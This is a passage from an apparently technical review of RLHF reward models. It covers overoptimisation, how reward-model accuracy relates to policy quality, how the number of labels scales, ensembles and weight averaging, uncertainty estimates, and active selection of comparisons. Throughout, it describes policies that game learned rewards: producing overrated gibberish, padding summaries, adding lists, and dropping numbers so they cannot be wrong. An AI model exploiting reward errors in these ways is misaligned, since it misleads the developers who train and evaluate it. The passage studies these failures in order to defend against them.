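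Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and scores for random text mostly looked light-tailed too. They also searched for text that the larger model would score as highly as possible. Answering with the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search found no sign of enormous errors, but it covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a few.

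Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors weren't independent. In one of their examples, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right except for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, a score above 6 comes from one of these middling answers about a million times as often as from an answer whose true quality is that high. A developer who selects for very high scores will therefore get middling answers almost every time.

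Related mathematical work also finds that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that bell-curve errors weaken the link between the measure and the goal only slowly, while errors that follow a power law can reverse it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the outcome also depends on how the error varies with the goal. A developer can't easily check either property with a random sample of comparisons, which will seldom include extreme cases.

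### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, even if they differed in model size and training data. They found only weak evidence for this, and later experiments give reason not to rely on the idea.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement achieved by a policy optimised against that proxy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

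Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which understates it. But their reward models differed only in label noise, and accuracy is likely to predict less when models also differ in training data and design. Even in this favourable setting, proxies with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. Under strong optimisation, the true score hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

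Ranking five answers per test prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. For the same number of comparisons, however, the extra answers gave no significant advantage in reinforcement learning. The choice of prompts can matter more. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a public benchmark was negatively correlated with how well the trained policies did, while accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted their performance much better.

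A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a model gives a policy's likely answers scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the order may be perfect, but training gets almost no signal about which answers to make more common. They proved that the minimum training time grows as the variance of these scores shrinks. A variance a thousand times smaller makes their lower bound on training time ten times as long. The variance also depends on which answers the policy gives, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another very slowly.

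This failure is less dangerous than overoptimisation, because the policy improves slowly instead of getting worse. But the accuracy test does not detect either problem, so a method that reaches the same accuracy with half the labels may still produce a worse policy.

### A formula for the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true score grows roughly as:

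$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

More optimisation helps when $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, because the policy hasn't yet learned all it can from the labels. When $K$ is larger, the labels limit what the policy can learn, and optimising further risks overoptimisation.

The formula comes from a simple model of choosing among random candidates. The best of $N$ independent draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and only a fraction $p$ of those are relevant to a new prompt, so we can't use the labels to find anything better than the best of about $2pM$ candidates. If $p$ is 1%, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 4.5. Aouad and colleagues also proved that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even with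 noisy labels.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach. They then fitted several curves to the results from ten training-set sizes. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57.1%.

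Labels have steeply diminishing returns, but the exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variance, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish its fit from that of the logarithm's square root. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. On either curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons brings no more improvement than going from 3,000 to 30,000, but takes ten times as many extra labels.

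The team also tested noisy labels. A program drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's preference. The curve kept its shape, but the fits were looser, at 94.7% to 96.3%, compared with the 97% to 99% given in the abstract. With the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted very slightly better.

This is encouraging for developers with unreliable raters, but less so than the one-third error rate in the labels suggests. Bradley-Terry noise mostly flips labels when the two answers have similar scores. If they differ by one point, the label is wrong 27% of the time, and if they differ by three points, 5% of the time. The flips were also independent, so they tended to cancel out over many comparisons, which a bias that most raters share, such as the liking for copied sentences in the 2019 summaries, doesn't do.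 The fits alone also don't show that the noise did no harm, because a curve can keep its shape and still be lower.

The number of prompts and the length of training increased along the curve with the number of labels. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The proxies made one pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update, so they received one update on the smallest set and 500 on the largest. Part of the gain may come from more varied prompts or longer training. The four-pass test of 2022 suggests that longer training alone adds little, but Aouad and colleagues didn't repeat it, and it may not apply to a training run as short as one update.

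The theory could give developers a rule for when to stop optimising, because it implies that the allowed divergence should grow with $\log(pM)$. In best-of-n the divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, so the number of answers to draw can grow in proportion to the number of labelled comparisons. But the rule doesn't determine the number itself, because nobody knows $p$. With 100,000 comparisons, it suggests drawing about 2,700 answers if $p$ is 1%, but only about 27 if $p$ is 0.01%.

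The team avoided this difficulty by using the gold scores to find the best n, which a developer can't do without paying for more human ratings. They also trained no policies. Besides best-of-n, they only reweighted the 8,192 stored answers to imitate an ideal KL-penalised policy. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never give, and a reward model is least reliable on those answers.

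## Groups of reward models as a defence

Reward models fitted to the same labels can give an unfamiliar answer very different scores. If five models all score an answer highly, the score is more trustworthy than if only one does. A developer can therefore train the policy against a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. This takes more compute but no extra labels, because all the models can train on the same comparisons.

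### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ models into one:

$$\text{mean} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{penalised mean} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The penalty is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

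| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Better, but one model underrates it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish that one model overrates | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |

Each rule picks a different answer. The mean picks the gibberish, because one huge error outweighs four correct scores. The minimum avoids the gibberish but also rejects the best answer, because that answer has one low score. The penalised mean picks the best answer here, but with $\lambda$ above about 2 it would pick the plain one.

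The minimum and the penalty make sense only if the models' scores share a zero point, and training on comparisons doesn't give them one. If one model scored every answer five points lower than the others, the minimum would be that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

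The penalised mean has another oddity. It gives the gibberish −6, although no model scored it below 0. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives the penalised mean with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For the three answers in the table, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 1.0, 1.5 and 0.2. It still rejects the gibberish, but its result is never below the lowest score in the ensemble.

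Hahami and colleagues propose setting $\beta$ to the strength of the KL penalty, so that the developer has nothing left to tune. They ran no experiments, and they admit that they set the two equal for simplicity. With a KL penalty of 0.01, their proposal gives $\lambda = 50$, whereas Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in a reinforcement learning run. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical relative error of about 71%.

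### A test with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues adopted the design that Gao and colleagues had used to measure overoptimisation, in which a gold model replaces human raters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model compared two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. Because human raters often disagree, the team also made a version of the data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. The five members of an ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order in which they saw the comparisons.

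In best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles reached a final gold score about 30% higher than a single reward model with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the reward scale puts zero, so the absence of a fall in the gold score is better evidence.

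Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse.

The penalty seems to have helped by discouraging the policy from moving towards answers on which the models disagreed. During training with noisy labels, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. The larger increase is what one would expect if the policy was exploiting errors that only some of the models made.

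Ensembles may work less well with human labels than with the labels Coste and colleagues used. The team added errors to its labels artificially, presumably at random. But when most human raters share a bias, such as the 2019 raters' liking for copied sentences, every reward model in the ensemble can learn it.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and chat assistant replies for two of their three tasks. They also tested whether reward models built from one pretrained model are too similar, as Gleave and Irving had suspected. They pretrained five versions of T5, a language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values and the sample of text. The team then fine-tuned each version five times, which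 gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five with either shared or separate pretraining.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. That could simply mean that several answers were about equally good. However, models with the same pretraining as the one that picked an answer also scored that answer higher than the other models did, so they seem to have shared some of its errors.

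For best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. On average, it won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These figures are for the largest reward models, with the ensembles averaging their members' scores.

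The choice of rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. One reason may be that Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 answers per prompt. The mean's main weakness is rare, very large errors, which a search through 12,500 answers is far more likely to find.

In reinforcement learning, quality fell most often with single reward models, and in many cases with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members were pretrained separately, it fell only with the smallest ones. The judge in these tests was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could have learned the same mistakes. The team found more reward hacking when it used another language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons as the judge. An evaluator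 trained on the same labels as an ensemble can therefore make the ensemble look safer than it is.

### Errors that every member shares

No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all the models make. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the outputs of trained policies with the labelled data, and found several:

| Task | In the labelled data | After training against the ensemble |
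|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists | About 50% did |
| Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more | Length doubled, and so did a measure of copying |

The third task rewarded news summaries for agreeing with the article. The trained policies wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary without numbers can't get one wrong. In all three tasks, the ensemble members were pretrained separately, but this did not prevent the problem.

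A small calculation shows why disagreement gives so little warning. Suppose longer summaries were slightly better in the labelled data, and five models learned to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per word. A policy that adds 100 useless words raises the mean by 2.0 points, the minimum by 1.8, and the penalised mean by 1.99 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. The penalty grows with the square of the number of added words, so it eventually outweighs the gain from adding more, but here only after 10,000 useless words.

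Disagreement tends to be most informative near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between models change whether an answer is rated good or bad. Far from the training data, models that learned the same pattern can all extend it in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore recommend research on methods that account for an output's distance from the labelled examples.

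### Averaging the models themselves

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computing of one to score an answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. This produces a single reward model that needs no more memory or computing to run than any one of its members, though the developer still has to fine-tune them all.

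Averaging parameters works only if the models start from the same pretrained model, because they then stay similar enough after fine-tuning for the average to work. WARM therefore can't use the separately pretrained models that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Ramé and colleagues got some variety by changing the order of the data, the learning rate and the point in earlier training from which each reward model started.

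They also give a theoretical reason why averaging parameters might be better than averaging scores. In a simplified model, a feature that a fraction $p$ of training runs learn has a weight of $p$ in the average score but only $p^2$ in the averaged model. A quirk that one run in ten learns would therefore have a weight of 10% in the average score and 1% in the averaged model. In experiments with 25% of the labels flipped, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels. But if every run learns an error, $p$ is 1 and the error keeps its full weight with either method.

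On Reddit summaries, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The language model that had labelled the training data also judged the summaries, so this figure measures agreement with the source of the labels. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is also limited, because computing demands restricted those to two members, though an averaged model made from only two members still did better than the ensembles. Averaging ten members instead of six delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it or raise the peak.

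A developer can also save computation by giving one large model several final layers, each producing its own score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three such layers on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found less overoptimisation than with a single score. Because these layers share the rest of the model, they probably have more errors in common than separately fine-tuned models do.

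### Which uncertainty estimates are best

In *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- several small networks on top of one frozen language model;
- several sets of small adjustments to the whole language model, called adapters;
- one model with random parts switched off, to see how much its scores change;
- one final layer, with a statistical calculation of how precisely the labels determine its parameters.

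Each method gives a range of plausible scores for every answer. The team counted a prediction as confident if the ranges for the two answers didn't overlap. Its main measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones. The team also measured how well calibrated the predictions were. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, though the second and third methods used models with at most 4 billion. The training sets contained between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

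None of the four methods was best in every setting. The statistical calculation usually scored highest, but the small networks beat it on one training set. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, here one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. This finding is useful because most earlier projects started from general-purpose models, but it helps less with saving labels, since the Skywork models had already learned from about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence.

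All four methods start from a single pretrained model, so they may miss errors that come from it. The team tested them on a public benchmark of ordinary comparisons and trained no policies, to study the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. The results therefore can't show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

### Penalties in later policy training

RewardUQ cites several projects, including some from 2025, that penalised uncertain rewards while training a policy or removed uncertain examples. Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards both when an ensemble's estimates disagree and when human annotators do. In the best case, the method reduced reward hacking by 93.6%, but several of the nine algorithms in the comparison, such as PPO, have no specific defence against it. The tests used simple decision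 problems and simulated robots, so they provide little evidence about reward models that share a pretrained language model.

More caution may not always be safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model closer to its starting policy during offline training led to more reward hacking in later online training. The reward came from an ensemble of three reward models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. But the caution tested was a limit on how far the policy could move, so the result isn't direct evidence against penalising disagreement between the reward models.

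### What the extra computing buys

The computing resources an ensemble needs depend on how large its members are compared with the policy. Five of Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter models have 220 million parameters in total, less than a sixth of the policy's 1.4 billion. Five of their largest models have 6.5 billion, more than four times as many as the policy. Adding a fourth member brought a noticeable improvement, but adding a fifth usually didn't. More labels and larger reward models added to the gains from the ensemble.

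Separate pretraining costs much more, because a developer has to repeat the most expensive stage of training for every member. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but these are small by current standards. Few developers could justify pretraining five large language models just to build a better ensemble.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n test, the summary chosen by a single reward model lost to the starting policy's summary 14.7% of the time. The ensemble with shared pretraining cut these losses by about a seventh, and the separately pretrained one by about a third. A few fine-tuned members and a weak KL penalty therefore seem worth the extra computation when the reward models are small. The ensemble mainly removes errors peculiar to one model. To correct the members' shared preference for long summaries or lists, a developer needs new information, such as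 human judgements of the trained policy's current outputs.

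## Choosing comparisons during training at Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026

A developer who wants people to judge a policy's latest outputs still has to decide which ones to show them. Gleave and Irving's rules for selecting comparisons from an existing pool did no better than random choice. A team at Google DeepMind had more success by generating many new answers to each prompt and then choosing two to compare.

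### Two answers out of a hundred

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues trained only a reward model and left the language model unchanged. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small model, wrote 100 answers, and a selection rule picked two. A second reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, simulated a person's choice between them. To test the first reward model, the team used it to pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers and measured how often the simulator preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

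The learned reward model consisted of ten small networks, called heads, each of which turned Gemini Nano's internal representation of an answer into a score. The training loss pulled each head towards its own random starting values, which helped keep the heads different. Together, the heads form a simple epistemic neural network, which is a network with an extra input that changes its prediction. Here the extra input selects a head, and the spread of the heads' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

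The team compared two ways of using that spread. Infomax picks the pair on which the heads' predictions vary most, much like the 2017 Atari rule. Double Thompson sampling builds on a method from 1933 for choosing between options of uncertain value. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of values at random and takes the best option under it, so it picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. The double version draws a head at random, takes the answer with that head's highest score, and then draws again until a different answer comes up. Suppose three heads score four answers:

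| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Infomax picks C and D because the heads' predictions about which is better conflict strongly. But every head scores both below A and B, so the label would only show which of two poor answers is worse. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B because each gets the highest score from at least one head.

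Over five runs, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Double Thompson sampling matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. It also clearly beat the best rule that used a single score per answer, so the uncertainty estimates helped.

The simulated labels were noisy. Two labels for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, about as often as they would if raters preferred one answer 75% of the time. So noise alone probably doesn't explain why selection failed in 2022. The choice of pairs may matter more, since these rules could select from 4,950 pairs of new answers for every prompt.

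### Sixteen answers and a hundred heads

All the win rates in the 2024 experiments levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the whole reward model and also the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had been through ordinary fine-tuning but not RLHF. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, again trained on human feedback, simulated the raters.

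Training proceeded in rounds of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, 100 heads predict the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other.
3. The simulated rater labels the pair on which these predictions have the highest variance.
4. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels, and the policy then trains against the updated reward model.

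Each head adds together the outputs of two networks, a small random one that never changes and a larger one that training adjusts. Suppose the labels imply that an answer deserves a score of 0.5. If the fixed network gives it 0.8 in one head and −0.6 in another, the trained networks learn to add −0.3 and 1.1, and the heads agree. On an answer unlike any labelled so far, the trained networks haven't learned these corrections, so the heads still differ. Because the fixed networks make the heads disagree from the start, this design addresses the problem Gleave and Irving suspected in their ensembles, that the members started out too similar.

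All 100 heads still use the same representation of the answer from one shared language model, so they can all make the same mistake. An additional head supplies the scores for training the policy, and only its updates change the shared model. Asghari and colleagues report that this arrangement adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

In their example of what the rule selects, the prompt asked whether a passage about water in vegetables expressed a positive or negative sentiment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", for which a label would give almost no information about which meaning is right. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet been trained, so at least in this case, untrained heads can separate a difference in meaning from a difference in wording.

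The team's choice of infomax is surprising, because double Thompson sampling had outperformed it in 2024. One possible reason is that the policy now improves during training. Poor answers become rarer among the 16 candidates, so infomax may waste fewer labels on them.

### Updating the policy without a collapse

The policy update uses the reward model's prediction $p$, the chance that a rater would prefer answer $y$ to another answer $y'$:

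$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta D(\bar\pi, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term makes $y$ more likely if $p$ is above one half and less likely if $p$ is well below one half. The second term pulls the policy towards an anchor, $\bar\pi$, whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. The distance between the policy and the anchor is $D$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull.

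A moving anchor restrains the policy less than the usual KL penalty does. Because the anchor follows the policy, it mainly limits how fast the policy changes, so the policy can still change a lot over thousands of updates.

Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches, and their win rates fell sharply. Going back to an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than adding the nudge.

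Every pair enters the update in both orders. If $p$ is 0.8, the better answer gets a push of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the pushes become +0.35 and −0.25, so the update makes the sampled answers more likely overall. The extra pushes would cancel on average if the policy drew these answers exactly from its own probabilities. But for these candidates it chooses each token, or piece of a word, from only the five most likely ones, so the nudge tends to move probability towards likely text and away from rare tokens. That could be how it prevents the collapse, although Asghari and colleagues don't test this.

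For each labelled prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. It then trains on another 64 prompts without new labels, using only the reward model's scores. One label can therefore affect many answers that nobody compared. When the team updated the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, the results were somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online method.

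### Where the tenfold saving came from

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, all with up to 200,000 labels:

| Algorithm | Answers that receive labels | When the models train |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two random answers from the starting policy | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two random answers from the latest retrained policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
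| Online RLHF | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The highest-variance pair out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 labels |

Google DeepMind researchers measured each policy's win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. If each comparison took five minutes, labeling time would fall from about 16,700 hours to under 1,700.

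Both online updating and the choice of pairs contributed. A reviewer for the AI research newsletter The Weekly Salt notes in *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* that periodic and plain online RLHF helped but didn't close the gap. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates but don't state how many labels plain online RLHF needed to match the offline result, so the tenfold figure can't be divided precisely between online updating and the choice of pairs.

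The comparison between the two online algorithms is cleaner because they train on the same schedule and differ mainly in which pair gets the label. Information-directed exploration also has a larger scoring head, but the team found that such a head didn't improve the other algorithms.

The gain from offline to online RLHF is harder to interpret, because the two methods differ in more than when labels are collected. The online policy learns from the best and worst of 16 answers, while the offline policy learns from two random ones. The online update also includes the nudge. A developer who collects every label in advance might therefore get some of the gain by making the same changes to policy training.

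Offline RLHF is also a weak baseline for developers who already collect labels in rounds. Switching would reduce the number of labels they need by less than a factor of ten. The experiment provides little evidence about such developers with small label budgets, because the periodic method first retrained after 25,600 labels and so was still the same as offline RLHF at 20,000.

The language model never changed in the 2024 experiment, so the tenfold saving came from selection alone. This is separate evidence that choosing pairs can matter a great deal. But random pairs from a fixed model seldom include the very good answers that a reward model has to distinguish in best-of-100 sampling. Updating the language model makes good answers more common, so it should already provide some of the benefit of selection in 2024.

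### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. They didn't measure this. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended it:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and each method has its own $a$ and $b$. The win rate is 50% when $n$ equals $a$ and approaches 100% as $n$ grows, faster when $b$ is larger.

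Write $a_1$ and $b_1$ for exploration and $a_0$ and $b_0$ for offline RLHF. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels, $N$, that would match $n$ exploration labels:

$$N = a_0\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0}, \qquad \text{so the gain } \frac{N}{n} \text{ grows in proportion to } n^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$$

The projection therefore depends heavily on the ratio $b_1/b_0$. Going from 20,000 labels to a million is a 50-fold increase. For the gain to rise from 10 to 1,000 over that range, the ratio has to be about 2.2. Small changes in it make a large difference:

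| Ratio $b_1/b_0$ | Projected gain at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 70 |
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.2 | About 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The offline curve also has to be extended much further than the exploration curve, to a billion labels rather than a million, which is 5,000 times the largest number measured rather than five times. Any gain estimated for more than about 20,000 exploration labels relies on extrapolation, because matching their performance would take more offline labels than the experiment had.

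The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If exploration levelled off below that, as the win rates in the 2024 experiments did, the true gain could be far smaller. If offline RLHF levelled off first, no number of offline labels would let it catch up, and the gain would have no limit. The data can't distinguish these cases, so the thousandfold saving is a guess about the shape of the two curves, while the tenfold saving was measured.

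### A simulator that supplies the labels and judges the results

The same Gemini-based reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the trained policies. Like the gold-model method that Gao and colleagues used, this setup can reveal when a policy exploits errors in the learned reward model, as may have happened when the earlier online methods collapsed. It can't reveal when a policy exploits errors in the Gemini-based model itself.

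If the simulator overrates long answers, for example, it will count longer answers from the policy as an improvement, and a more efficient learner will learn the bias from fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be complex, as people's are. That makes the learning problem more realistic, but the simulator's preferences can still differ from people's.

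The test prompts came from the same internal Google collection as the training prompts, so the experiment also didn't test unusual inputs. The team didn't use the finished reward model to train a new policy either. Learned rewards had failed that test in Atari.

Other researchers can't easily check the result, because the prompts aren't public and Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. They developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so the size of the gain may also depend on how well they tuned each one.

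### A limit on how many questions to ask

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, approached the problem from theory. Instead of choosing the best pair for every prompt, their algorithm decides whether a pair needs a label at all. They proved that the total number of labels then has a limit, however long the algorithm runs:

$$\text{labels} \;\lesssim\; \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

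This leaves out constants and logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine an answer's reward, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between a best answer and any worse one.

The limit exists because labels keep reducing uncertainty. With one feature, the uncertainty after $n$ labels is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it falls below a threshold $\Gamma$ after about $1/\Gamma^2$ labels. With $d$ features, this takes about $d/\Gamma^2$ labels. To avoid confusing the best answer with a slightly worse one, the threshold has to be about $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$. Substituting this gives a limit of about $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, after which the algorithm never needs another.

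The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer knows $\Delta$, or finds a workable value by trial and error. Neither assumption fits language models well. With 1,000 features and $\Delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a limit of 100 million labels. Open-ended prompts also have many answers that are almost equally good, which makes $\Delta$ tiny, and halving $\Delta$ quadruples the limit. The theorem explains why a learner can eventually stop requesting labels, but it doesn't give a developer a useful estimate of how many to collect.

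For their experiments, Ji and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It derives an answer's score from how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Their practical method, ADPO, requests a label only when the two answers' scores differ by less than 1.5. (The printed formula reverses this inequality, but the text and results make the rule clear.) Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, as SURF did with robots. A difference of 1.5 means the model gives one answer an 82% chance of being preferred, a much lower threshold than SURF's 99%.

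This rule is a form of uncertainty sampling, which did no better than random choice in Gleave and Irving's test. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proof, which uses a different measure of uncertainty, doesn't apply to ADPO.

| Training | Labels used | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, part of the way through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
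| DPO, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 28.81 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |

ADPO scored slightly higher than DPO trained on all the labels, while using about half as many. But the labels after the first 35,700 barely improved DPO's score on these benchmarks. ADPO's advantage comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO with all the labels averaged 62.0.

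Choosing which pairs to label didn't help by itself either. Without its own predictions as extra labels, ADPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO did with fewer labels. When ADPO relied more heavily on those predictions, the maths score with 16,000 labels fell to 20.39, well below where the model had started.

Ji and colleagues describe the labels as human preferences, but the dataset is probably a version of UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model.

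### Clear differences instead of close calls

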